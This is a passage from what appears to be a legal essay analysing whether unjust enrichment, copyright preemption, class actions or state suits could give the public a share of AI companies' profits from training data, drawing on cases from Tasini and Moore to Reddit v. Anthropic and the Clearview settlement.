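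Li and Lee also note that Google and OpenAI have begun to pay large sums to license data. These deals show that data has a market price, but they are weaker evidence of a legal duty to pay, because a company may buy a license to get fresh text in a convenient form or to avoid a lawsuit.

Mistake is a narrow ground for a claim because English judges distinguish a mistake about existing facts from a wrong prediction. Someone who accepted Facebook's terms in 2010 without foreseeing chatbots made a wrong prediction. Someone who posts today in the false belief that the platform doesn't train on posts has a better case, but only against the platform.

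The main difficulty with Li and Lee's proposal is the remedy. They say that owners could recover without proving that the company acted wrongly, and could recover profits larger than their own losses. In the van example, the owner would collect the $900 without showing that the plumber acted wrongly. For the recovery of profits, Li and Lee rely on a section of the American *Restatement*, an influential summary of case law, that deals with interference with intellectual property. But they also say that the claimant must establish ownership and misappropriation.

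Utsunomiya and colleagues go further and suggest that disgorgement may sometimes extend to the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has already made several companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Such an order punishes the company, but a deleted model earns no profits for the public to share.

Li and Lee limit their proposal to protected data, which includes copyrighted works, personal information and people's voices. They accept that a company could defend itself by showing that its text came from the public domain, so their argument would not support a claim over the old encyclopedia. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's argument would leave out most of the amateurs who wrote the modern web.

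### The Huffington Post's unpaid bloggers

Courts have already had to decide what a business owes to people whose unpaid contributions made it valuable. Between 2005 and 2011, many people blogged without pay for the Huffington Post, a news website. AOL then bought the site for about $315 million. Jonathan Tasini and four other writers sued on behalf of all the unpaid contributors for at least $105 million, a third of the price.

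The writers said their posts cost the site nothing and raised its Google ranking, according to Courthouse News. They also complained that the site hid how many people read each post, and therefore how much advertising income it brought in. Their brief, *Tasini v. Huffington Opposition to MTD* (2011), argued that no court had yet decided whether a company owes restitution when unpaid writers it has solicited create a valuable internet property.

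Judge John Koeltl of the Southern District of New York rejected the unpaid Huffington Post bloggers' claim in *Tasini v. AOL, Inc* (2012). New York courts require a claimant to have expected some payment, and the site had made clear from the start that it would not pay, as Balasubramani (2012) notes in *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot*. The writers had agreed to work for exposure and had received it. *Bloggers lose $105m pay claim against Huffington Post* quotes Koeltl's description of the suit as an attempt "to change the rules of the game after the game has been played." Mass Law Blog's *You Want to Blog for Huffpost?* (2012) reports that an appeals court also rejected the claim in December 2012.

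*Tasini* is discouraging for anyone who wants to sue a forum or social network over posts they knowingly gave it for free. It gives much less support to an outside AI company that collected the posts, because Koeltl relied on a bargain between the writers and the site, and most people whose text trained a model never had a bargain with its developer. But the writers could identify the site, the posts and the sale price and still recovered nothing, so making someone else rich is not enough to support a claim.

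### Patients, families and tracked users

John Moore had more to complain about than the bloggers. He had leukemia, and surgeons at the UCLA Medical Center removed his spleen in 1976. His doctor, David Golde, used cells from the spleen to develop a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely, and the university patented it. Over the next seven years, Golde had Moore travel from Seattle several times to give more samples and, according to Moore, hid the commercial purpose. A biotechnology company gave Golde the right to 75,000 shares, and together with a drug company agreed to pay him and the university at least $440,000.

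In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California let Moore sue his doctor, Golde, for failing to disclose his research and financial interests in Moore's cells. It rejected Moore's claim of conversion, the civil wrong of treating another person's property as one's own, which would have given him a stake in products made from the cells. Moore had also pleaded unjust enrichment, but the trial court had never ruled on it.

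Two of the majority's reasons for rejecting conversion would help an AI company. The judges said the valuable genetic material was the same in everyone and "no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in the spine." A developer could similarly argue that a model learns patterns common to millions of texts. The judges also held that the cell line was the researchers' invention and legally distinct from the cells Moore had supplied, much as a model is distinct from its training text.

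The majority also worried about innocent researchers who might receive cells without knowing where they came from. A small company that builds on another developer's model would have a better claim to that protection than the developer that collected the text. Justice Mosk, in dissent, thought it "inequitable and immoral" to deny Moore a share, because the cell line could not have existed without him. People who want the public to share in AI profits make much the same argument, which did not persuade the majority.

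Families affected by Canavan disease, a fatal inherited illness, did better in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc* (S.D. Fla. 2003). In 1987 a parent, Greenberg, asked the physician Reuben Matalon to look for the gene that causes the disease. Families and charities supplied blood, urine, autopsy samples and money, and shared a registry of affected families. Matalon's team isolated the gene in 1993. His hospital patented it and began charging for testing, although the families had understood that tests would be affordable and that the research would stay in the public domain.

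Judge Moreno dismissed every claim except unjust enrichment. The hospital argued that the families had lost nothing and had obtained the gene and the test they wanted. The families replied that they would never have contributed on those terms. Moreno found that they had described an investment of time and resources in a "continuing research collaboration," which was more than a donation. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, and the parties settled the same year. The hospital kept its royalties on clinical tests but let researchers use the gene without paying.

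*Greenberg* is the most encouraging of these cases for a collective claim, because the court let a group argue that a patent holder had profited unfairly from what they built together. But the families knew the researcher and had given him their samples for a purpose that they said he later abandoned. Volunteers who record speech for a dataset that a developer promises to keep open but later sells might be in the same position. Internet users in general lack that kind of relationship, because no AI developer asked for their text or promised them anything.

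In 1951, shortly before Henrietta Lacks died, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her tumor without her consent. The resulting HeLa cell line became one of the most widely used in medicine. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells HeLa products, for its net profits from them. The only claim was unjust enrichment, and the company settled on confidential terms in 2023. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the estate's similar suit against the drug company Ultragenyx.

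The Maryland ruling matters because Ultragenyx had not taken the cells. If other courts accept the same reasoning, a company might owe money for using material that it knows someone else took wrongfully, and this could include a developer that trains on a pirate library. But the estate's claim involved one person and one taking, so it did not have to explain how its share related to those of millions of other contributors.

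The Ninth Circuit's decision in the *Facebook Internet Tracking* case (2020) involved contributors on that scale. Users alleged that Facebook had tracked their visits to other websites after they logged out, despite suggesting that it wouldn't, and had used the data to sell advertising. A lower court had dismissed most of the claims, partly because the users had lost no money. The appeals court disagreed and held that California law gives people a stake in profits that a company earned unjustly from their data, even if they never planned to sell the data and it lost none of its value. Facebook agreed in 2022 to settle for $90 million.

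This is the best American authority for recovering profits without a loss, and it removes one objection to a claim by the forum writer, who must still show why the profit was unjust. The users had described a secret intrusion into private browsing, which is a wrong in itself. Someone who posts advice on an open forum wants strangers to read it, so a company that reads it is much harder to describe as an intruder.

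### What each claimant gave up

The novelist lost the price of a copy because the company took the book from a pirate site, and may also have lost a license fee. These are ordinary losses to a particular person, and copyright law already provides a remedy for them.

The forum writer spent perhaps an hour on an answer about diabetes, meant for the person who had asked, and it is still online under the writer's name. *Tasini* would probably defeat a suit against the forum, and a suit against the developer would have to overcome the objection about incidental benefits. The forum's owner may have a better claim, because it has lost fees that other companies pay for access. Reddit has pleaded unjust enrichment against Anthropic, and the publisher Ziff Davis has done so against OpenAI, but federal copyright law may displace such claims.

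Training an AI model on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* takes nothing away from its readers. One could argue that the public paid for the work in advance, because readers paid higher prices for decades while it was in copyright. That is a fair account of the bargain behind copyright, but those readers bought the same freedom to copy that the AI company is using.

### The damaged commons as a loss

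A better reply starts from the warning by Chan and colleagues that chatbots draw people away from the sites where others write new text. There is some evidence for this. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with similar Russian and Chinese forums whose users had little access to ChatGPT. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to the others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by half since January 2024, mainly because automated programs were collecting material for AI.

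The Wikimedia Foundation's server costs come closest to a loss that a court could recognize, because AI companies use those servers heavily and save money at the foundation's expense. But the claimant would be the foundation rather than the public, and the claim would cover part of its hosting bill, not a share of AI rents.

Stack Overflow's decline is a larger loss, but it is less connected to the use of anyone's text. The site would have lost the same visitors to an equally good chatbot whose developer had paid for all its training text. The harm comes from competition, which the law generally allows, rather than from training on free material.

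Pollution offers a more promising comparison. Kaplan has argued elsewhere, with Maytal Gilboa and Roee Sarel, that unjust enrichment can apply to climate change. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the money it would have spent on treatment, and the loss falls on everyone downstream. Likewise, an AI company might save money by drawing on forums and encyclopedias without helping to replenish them. On this theory, the public does have a loss that corresponds to the company's saving.

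A judge would still need to know how much of the decline each company had caused, and what the forums would have looked like without chatbots. The award would also have to account for the cheap or free AI that the public gets in return. If the AI is worth more than the damage to the forums, the public as a whole has no net loss to recover.

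## Federal copyright law as a bar to state-law claims

Federal law can preempt claims based on unjust enrichment, state constitutions and, on the safer view, the public trust. A claimant could prove a benefit, a loss and an injustice and still lose because Congress has settled who may charge for copying a text. Judges have dismissed several claims against AI developers for this reason.

### How section 301 works

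States once protected some writings alongside the federal government. Congress replaced that dual system with a single federal one in 1976, according to the Justice Department's *Copyright Law -- Preemption Of State Law*. Section 301 of the Copyright Act now displaces a state-law right if the material is a kind that copyright covers and the right is equivalent to one that copyright grants.

Copyright covers written works, images, music and software, among other things. The congressional report on the 1976 act explained that states may not protect a work of these types even if it is too slight to qualify for copyright or has fallen into the public domain. The bar therefore applies to the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, although its copyright ended long ago. Courts have mostly applied it to the facts inside a work as well. In 1997 a federal appeals court refused to let the National Basketball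 Association use New York law to stop Motorola from sending live scores to pagers. Raw location records, which Huq chiefly had in mind for a public trust in data, may fall outside section 301 because a phone's log has no author.

Comparing the rights is harder. A copyright owner can stop others from copying, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying a work. A state-law right is equivalent if someone can violate it simply by doing one of those things. A state-law claim survives if the claimant must also prove an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

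Suppose a developer copies a private forum for people with diabetes. If a writer's state-law claim requires proof only that the developer copied the posts and profited, it is equivalent to a copyright claim, and federal law displaces it. If a moderator had promised to keep the posts secret and then sold them, the broken promise would be an extra element, because copyright has no rule about keeping confidences. Proof that the developer copied the posts knowingly would probably not count as an extra element, because it only describes the developer's state of mind while copying.

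Appeals courts disagree about whether federal copyright law bars contract claims over copying. In 1996 one court enforced the license on a CD-ROM of phone listings, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In 2022 another court rejected a contract claim against Google for displaying song lyrics transcribed by the website Genius, which does not own the copyright in the lyrics. The court held that the right to enforce a promise not to copy them was equivalent to copyright, so federal law barred the claim.

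### Unjust enrichment claims against AI developers

Programmers whose public code had been used to train a coding assistant were among the first to test whether federal copyright law bars state-law claims over AI training. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub* (January 2024), a federal judge in California dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because it mainly concerned unauthorized copying. The programmers kept their claim that the companies had broken open-source licenses. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (August 2024), a group of artists lost a similar claim over images used to train an image generator, but their copyright claims went ahead.

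Judge Sidney Stein followed both rulings in December 2025, when he dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI. Ziff Davis owns more than 45 publications and websites, including CNET and PCMag, and said that OpenAI had taken their articles for training without paying. According to the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, Stein reasoned that articles are literary works, which copyright plainly covers, and that American courts have generally found that unjust enrichment protects essentially the same rights as copyright. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* reports that he dismissed the claim with prejudice, so Ziff Davis may not file it again.

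Ziff Davis had also argued that OpenAI's programs in effect broke a technical lock, which a separate federal law forbids, when they ignored robots.txt. Websites use this file to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Stein compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, because it does nothing to stop visitors. Three days later he refused to let Ziff Davis rewrite the claim. Ziff Davis's main copyright claims remain, though OpenAI has asked to pause them until the court decides in the related cases whether training was fair use, according to the law firm McKool Smith.

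These rulings weaken a claim on behalf of the public. A state suing for all its residents would make the same complaint as Ziff Davis, that a company used text without paying for it, but unlike Ziff Davis, which owned the articles, the state would own almost none of the text.

### Reddit's extra elements

Reddit has had more success. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for copying forum posts to train Claude. Its users keep ownership of their posts, and Reddit did not allege copyright infringement. It pleaded unjust enrichment, breach of contract, interference with its servers and its contracts with users, and unfair competition.

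Anthropic moved Reddit's case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back. Thompson agreed that copyright covers Reddit's content but found that each claim involved more than copying. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Thompson relied on limits on how visitors may use the site, strain on its servers, Reddit's privacy promises to its users, and alleged false statements by Anthropic. Mondaq reports that one alleged falsehood was Anthropic's public claim to honor robots.txt files while its programs ignored Reddit's. The same conduct had not helped Ziff Davis, but Reddit could use it by alleging that Anthropic had misled people about it.

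Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) read the ruling as a sign that AI companies may not be able to rely on preemption. That seems premature. Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, and a federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt that it belongs in federal court. Thompson also took Reddit's allegations as they stood, before Anthropic had to answer them. Anthropic raised preemption again in state court in June 2026. At a hearing in August, Judge Harold Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule (Miller, 2026, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*).

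A New York judge ruled against Reddit on the same question in July 2026. Reddit had sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for copying Google's search results, and Perplexity, an AI search company that used it. Reddit alleged that they got past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because it was essentially about copying, and getting past the block did not make it a different kind of claim. Most of Reddit's federal claims about breaking a technical lock survived.

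The New York ruling is the better guide to unjust enrichment, because the judge was deciding whether the claim itself could go ahead. But in that case SerpApi and Perplexity took Reddit's posts from Google's results pages, so Reddit could not base its unjust enrichment claim on a user agreement, as it had against Anthropic.

Federal copyright law may bar even claims based on a contract. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, a company that copies and sells social media data. X relied on its terms of use, which prohibited this. But under those terms, users own their posts, and X has only a nonexclusive license, which gives it no right to stop others from copying them. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Alsup held that X could not use state law to build a "private copyright system" that conflicted with the one Congress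 had enacted. Anthropic could make a similar argument against Reddit.

Alsup's reasoning is sound on payment for copying. If X could charge for every copy of a post, the writer's choice to let people copy it freely would mean little. The reasoning is weaker where a company's programs slow down a website or collect messages that users have deleted, because those harms would exist even without copyright law.

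The extra elements in Reddit's claims come from its own user agreement and servers, so any award would go to the company rather than to the people who wrote the posts or to the public. A state attorney general who sued on behalf of the public would have no contract with the developer and no overloaded server. Privacy claims are the most likely exception, because the harm falls on residents themselves. The person who wrote about living with diabetes and later deleted the post might have a claim that copyright law does not preempt. But that claim would concern the use of medical details, which most training text does not contain.

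Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's theory that training is not copying could offer another way to avoid preemption under section 301. If training is not copying, a right to be paid for it is arguably not equivalent to a right to control copying. The judges in the cases about GitHub, Stability AI and OpenAI took a different view. A state that charged for a use of text that copyright law leaves free would also face an older limit on state power.

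### What states may not fence off

In *Sears, Roebuck v. Stiffel* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not forbid the copying of an article that has no patent or copyright, or award damages for the copying. Sears had copied a pole lamp made by Stiffel and sold it in stores for about what Stiffel charged its dealers. The lower courts found Stiffel's patents invalid but still held Sears liable for unfair competition under Illinois law, and ordered it to stop and to account for its profits. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. *Compco v. Day-Brite Lighting*, decided the same day, applied the rule to a fluorescent light fixture.

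The Court softened the rule in *Goldstein v. California* (1973), when it let California prosecute people who sold pirated tapes. Federal copyright did not then protect most existing sound recordings. Wiki Law School's *Copyright Law/State Law and Its Preemption* explains that the justices thought Congress had left the question unattended, so the states could address it. But a state may not restrict copying that Congress has deliberately allowed.

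*Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989) is the closest precedent on a state royalty for old texts. Bonito had designed a fiberglass boat hull and never applied for a patent. A 1983 Florida law prohibited using a finished boat to make a mold for copying its hull, which was a cheap method, but allowed copying by other means. Bonito sued Thunder Craft under that law, seeking Thunder Craft's profits among other remedies, and lost. A unanimous Supreme Court held that Florida had given boat builders something close to a patent in a design that federal law left open to everyone.

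A state trust that charged developers for training on the 1911 encyclopedia would probably fail for the same reason. A royalty, unlike Florida's law, forbids nothing, but *Sears* also rules out awards of money for copying, and a right to collect payment for each use is a large part of what a copyright owner has. Limiting the charge to training would probably not save it, because Florida's law was also narrow and applied to a single way of making a mold.

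Some ways of earning money from old texts would survive preemption. In 1979 the Supreme Court enforced a contract under which a manufacturer paid an inventor a royalty on a keyholder that the inventor had failed to patent. The manufacturer had agreed to pay, and the contract did not stop anyone else from copying the keyholder. A state library could likewise make careful scans of its collection and sell developers access to them, as long as others remained free to scan their own copies. Unlike the federal government, a state can also own copyright in some of its maps and reports. It would enforce that copyright under federal law, so preemption would not arise.

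A state may also tax a business that uses other people's works. In 1932 the Court let Georgia tax a film company's receipts from licensing copyrighted films. A tax on sales of AI services is likewise much less likely than a royalty to conflict with copyright law. Preemption does not limit Congress, which is why it could restore copyright in foreign works in the law that the Court upheld in *Golan v. Holder*.

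### The free-speech limit

The First Amendment also limits how states can control the use of information. Pharmacies keep records of which doctors prescribe which drugs. Data companies buy these records and turn them into reports that drug makers' salespeople use to choose which doctors to visit. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

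The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. Vermont let researchers and others use the records but not drug marketers, so it was restricting particular speakers because of what they wanted to say, without a strong enough reason. A rule that let universities train on public text but charged or barred AI companies would face the same objection, although courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

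Huq answers that the state would act as owner instead of regulator. This has some support in a 1999 case in which the Supreme Court let California limit who could get arrested people's addresses from the police. But in *Sorrell*, Justice Kennedy distinguished that case because the police held the addresses, whereas private companies held Vermont's pharmacy records. Under Huq's proposal, a city would acquire title to the data, but the data would stay on the companies' servers, so the Court would probably treat it more like Vermont's records.

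A uniform fee has a better chance than a ban. Kennedy suggested that Vermont might have had a stronger case if it had protected the records from nearly everyone, not only marketers. A charge on all large commercial users, whatever they do with the data, would not single out one group's message. But it would look more like an ordinary tax, and it would no longer depend on Huq's claim that the public owns the data.

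### Fair use in late 2026

Whether training infringes copyright depends largely on fair use, for which American judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took and the effect on the original's market. The two California rulings of June 2025 in favor of AI developers concerned models that did not substantially reproduce the works they had trained on, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. Judge Alsup decided the authors' case against Anthropic, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the other. Chhabria still warned about such training because a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for human-written ones. The law professor Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering by the other side.

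The first appellate ruling, on September 29, 2026, went against the AI company ROSS Intelligence, which had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but ROSS had trained its system partly on headnotes, the short summaries that the publisher Thomson Reuters adds to the opinions. ROSS's contractors used the headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions and answers, and a trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable jury could find otherwise.

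In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for the Third Circuit that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS used Thomson Reuters's material for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters, whose search service it wanted to replace. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system did not generate new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect the pending AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

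The ruling is most useful to claimants whose business an AI product replaces, such as a news publisher that loses readers to a chatbot. It helps novelists less, because their readers don't usually see a chatbot as a substitute for a particular book. Several larger cases were still open in the fall of 2026. In the combined suits against OpenAI, the last written arguments on fair use were due on November 6, with no hearing date set, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in a suit by music publishers over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery".

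A finding of fair use would weaken the argument that an AI company's gain is unjust. The Copyright Act provides that fair use is not infringement, so the company would have a legal ground for keeping what it earned from the copying. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan could reply that a lawful act can still create a debt, as in their comparison with the doctor. But a judge who finds fair use has already considered the harm to the market for the author's work and decided that the use may go ahead without payment. A state judge who then ordered payment for the same use would contradict that decision.

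Even if a court found that training is not fair use, section 301 would still displace an unjust enrichment claim for the same copying. Copyright owners could sue under federal law, which lets them recover an infringer's profits from the infringement, but the public would have no part in that suit because it does not own the copyrights.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no equivalent of section 301. German copyright law expressly leaves claims under other laws intact, so a German writer can sue for both infringement and unjust enrichment. But EU law limits how national governments can change authors' rights. A 2012 French law let a collecting society license digital copies of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice found the law incompatible with EU copyright rules because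 it did not ensure that each author would be told about the planned licensing. A national body that licensed everyone's writing to AI developers would face the same problem with living authors.

European governments have more room to charge for old works. Italy's heritage code requires payment for commercial reproduction of works in public collections, even when the artist died centuries ago, which comes close to a public royalty on the public domain. In 2022 a Venice court ordered the German company Ravensburger to stop selling a jigsaw puzzle of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man* without permission from the museum that owns the drawing. But a Stuttgart court held in 2024 that the Italian law did not apply outside Italy, so AI companies could avoid a similar charge on training as easily as one imposed by a single American state.

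British law also bars judge-made copyright. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows no "right in the nature of copyright" except under a statute, though it preserves claims for breach of confidence. An English judge who ordered a developer to pay for training on the 1911 encyclopedia would therefore be creating much the kind of right that the act leaves to Parliament. Britain has no general exception that lets commercial developers train on copyrighted works, and its exception for text and data mining covers only noncommercial research. Even so, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy.

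## Who can sue for everyone, and what they could recover

Even if federal copyright law doesn't block a claim, someone has to bring it. A forum post might earn only 20 cents from $10 billion of AI rents, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. American law has two ways for one suit to cover many people. In a class action, a few named people sue for everyone in the same position, and the result binds all members who don't opt out. In a suit as parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country," a state sues on behalf of its residents.

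### Class actions and the injury requirement

A federal judge can certify a class only under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The class must be too large for everyone to join the suit, its members' claims must raise common questions, and the people who sue must have claims typical of the class and protect the other members' interests. If the class mainly wants money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. The members would share the question of whether a developer may train on web pages without permission. But the judge would also have to ask who wrote each page, whether the writer had accepted a platform's terms and, for a copyright claim, whether the writer had registered the work.

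Every class member must also have been injured to recover money in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the other 6,332 could not recover damages, although the company had broken the same law in handling their files. The majority reasoned that an error in a database harms no one if nobody outside the company sees it.

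In November 2024 a federal judge in New York applied that rule to dismiss a suit over training data. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet had complained that OpenAI stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them, but the judge found that they had not identified a concrete harm from this. The Ninth Circuit's decision about Facebook's tracking is more favorable to plaintiffs, since it treated users' stake in unjustly earned profits as enough of an injury, but it came the year before *TransUnion*.

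State courts don't have to apply the federal injury requirement, so some plaintiffs prefer them. A group of Illinois residents sued Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, under the part of the state's biometric privacy law that governs profiting from biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI files to re-argue remand in biometric data privacy case*. They deliberately claimed no injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview wanted to be in federal court, but the Seventh Circuit sent the case back to state court in 2021, as Biometric Update's *Clearview AI biometric data privacy suit sent back to state court* reports. So a state legislature can give residents a right over their data and let its own courts enforce it, even where nobody can prove a loss.

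### The British contrast

English judges have made it hard to claim the same sum for everyone in a large group. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), the consumer advocate Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users in England and Wales. He said Google had bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's browser in 2011 and 2012 and tracked users to sell advertising. He suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total, and did not plan to prove anything about individual users.

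The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Lloyd's claim against Google. Lord Leggatt accepted that one person may sue for a group without its members' permission if they all have the same interest. But the data protection law of the time compensated people for damage or distress, not for the violation alone. Someone Google had tracked for months had a better claim than someone who had visited one page. Without individual evidence, Lloyd could claim only for the least harm every member must have suffered, which Leggatt thought was too trivial to compensate.

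Leggatt suggested that Lloyd could first ask for a ruling that Google had broken the law, and users could then claim damages separately. He recognized that Lloyd had not done so because a ruling alone brings in no money, and most users' damages would not cover the cost of proving them.

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients while DeepMind was developing an app for kidney disease. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of all the patients for misuse of private information. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024, again because Prismall could rely only on facts that were true of every patient, and some of the records contained very little information.

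Competition law is the main exception. Since 2015 a specialist British tribunal has been able to certify opt-out claims and award damages to the class as a whole. In 2024 it let the legal scholar Liza Lovdahl Gormsen proceed against Meta on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users. She still has to prove her claim that Meta abused its dominance by imposing unfair terms on their data.

### When a state sues for its residents

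A state that sues for its residents avoids Rule 23 and doesn't have to find or notify them. But it can't just take over their private disputes. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court required the state to have an interest of its own, such as the health or economic well-being of its residents in general. Puerto Rico met that test when it sued Virginia apple growers for turning away Puerto Rican workers, although fewer than 800 jobs were at stake. A state attorney general who sues an AI company over work lost by writers and illustrators could probably meet it too.

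Collecting money for that kind of harm is harder. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let Hawaii recover damages from oil companies for harm to its general economy, partly because residents and businesses could sue over the same overcharges. Congress responded in 1976 with a statute that lets state attorneys general claim triple damages on behalf of residents in antitrust cases. Attorneys general later used such powers against Apple over e-book prices, and in 2016 Apple paid customers $400 million, mostly as account credit. There is no similar statute for AI training.

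A state with the right law can recover large sums. A 2009 Texas statute bars companies from capturing a person's face geometry without consent. Only the attorney general can collect its penalties, which run up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sued Meta over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion. That is about $45 per resident, though the money went to the state. The case is more encouraging for claims over data than for claims over writing, because face geometry has no author and copyright law doesn't cover it.

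### The tobacco suits

States' largest claims of private enrichment at public expense were against tobacco companies. Smokers had sued the companies for forty years and nearly always lost, often because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued for the state instead. Mississippi had paid to treat sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Moore argued that the companies had unjustly avoided a cost they should have paid, and the companies could not say that the state had chosen to smoke.

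Most other states filed similar suits, usually adding claims for consumer fraud and antitrust violations. Four states, including Mississippi, settled separately for more than $35 billion. The other 46 signed a joint settlement in November 1998, which the companies expected to cost about $206 billion over 25 years.

No state won a judgment on the enrichment theory. Iowa's supreme court rejected it in 1998. In 1999 a federal appeals court threw out an unjust enrichment claim by union health funds that had also paid for smokers' treatment, because their losses were too remote from what the companies had done. The industry had other reasons to settle, since its damaging internal documents had become public and one bad verdict could have encouraged dozens more. The tobacco suits are therefore good evidence that states acting together can extract money from an industry, but not that judges accept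 the enrichment theory.

The tobacco settlement payments are also an unusual form of disgorgement. They vary with the number of cigarettes sold, and the largest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the joint settlement. Later smokers paid much of the cost, as they would have under a higher cigarette tax.

An attorney general who sued an AI company on this model would need an equivalent of the Medicaid bills, and the closest candidate is unemployment benefits for people who lost work to AI. But the company could answer, as it could about Stack Overflow's lost visitors, that a model trained on licensed text would have done the same harm. Tobacco companies could not use this licensing argument against the Medicaid claims.

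### Clearview AI

American courts have come closest to approving a public share in an AI company in a class action against Clearview, which copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Its database had about ten billion images by October 2021. People filed a series of suits after the *New York Times* described the company in January 2020, and a judicial panel combined eleven of them in Chicago.

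The people in the database had very different claims depending on where they lived. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the Seventh Circuit's opinion in the case, sets them out:

- Illinois residents relied on the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which provides for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.
- Californians relied on several laws, including one that provides for $750 when a company uses someone's identity commercially without consent.
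- Virginians and New Yorkers relied on laws about the use of a person's name or picture, and Virginians also on a computer crimes statute.
- Everyone else in the United States had only unjust enrichment and a request for a declaration that Clearview had broken the law.

The plaintiffs in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025) sought a remedy for unjust enrichment very close to what advocates of a public share in AI want. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, they wanted the defendants to pay their proceeds from people's personal information into a common fund or a trust.

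Clearview could not have paid a large judgment. Awards of $1,000 each to a million Illinois residents would have totaled $1 billion, and the class valued the whole company at about $225 million in January 2024. The mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, said Clearview could not pay even tens of millions. In a bankruptcy, other creditors would have been paid before the class. So in 2023 the two sides agreed to give the class a payment equivalent to 23 percent of the company, worth about $52 million at that valuation.

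The class would have received its payment if Clearview went public, merged or sold itself, but it would not have held shares or voted. Meanwhile, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the right to the payment, or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval, as long as he did so by September 30, 2027. If Clearview sold new shares to investors, the class's percentage would have shrunk along with the founders'. An investor who bought a fifth of the company through new shares would have reduced the class's 23 percent to 18.4 percent.

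After the lawyers' fee of 39.1 percent, the settlement gave each Illinois claimant ten shares of the remaining money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and anyone else one. The claims administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. If there were 100,000, with 20,000 from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 50,000 from elsewhere, then at the $225 million valuation an Illinois claimant would have received about $788, a claimant from one of the other three states about $394, and anyone else about $79. The payments would have been this large only because few people were likely to claim. If 200 million people had claimed, the average would have been about 16 cents.

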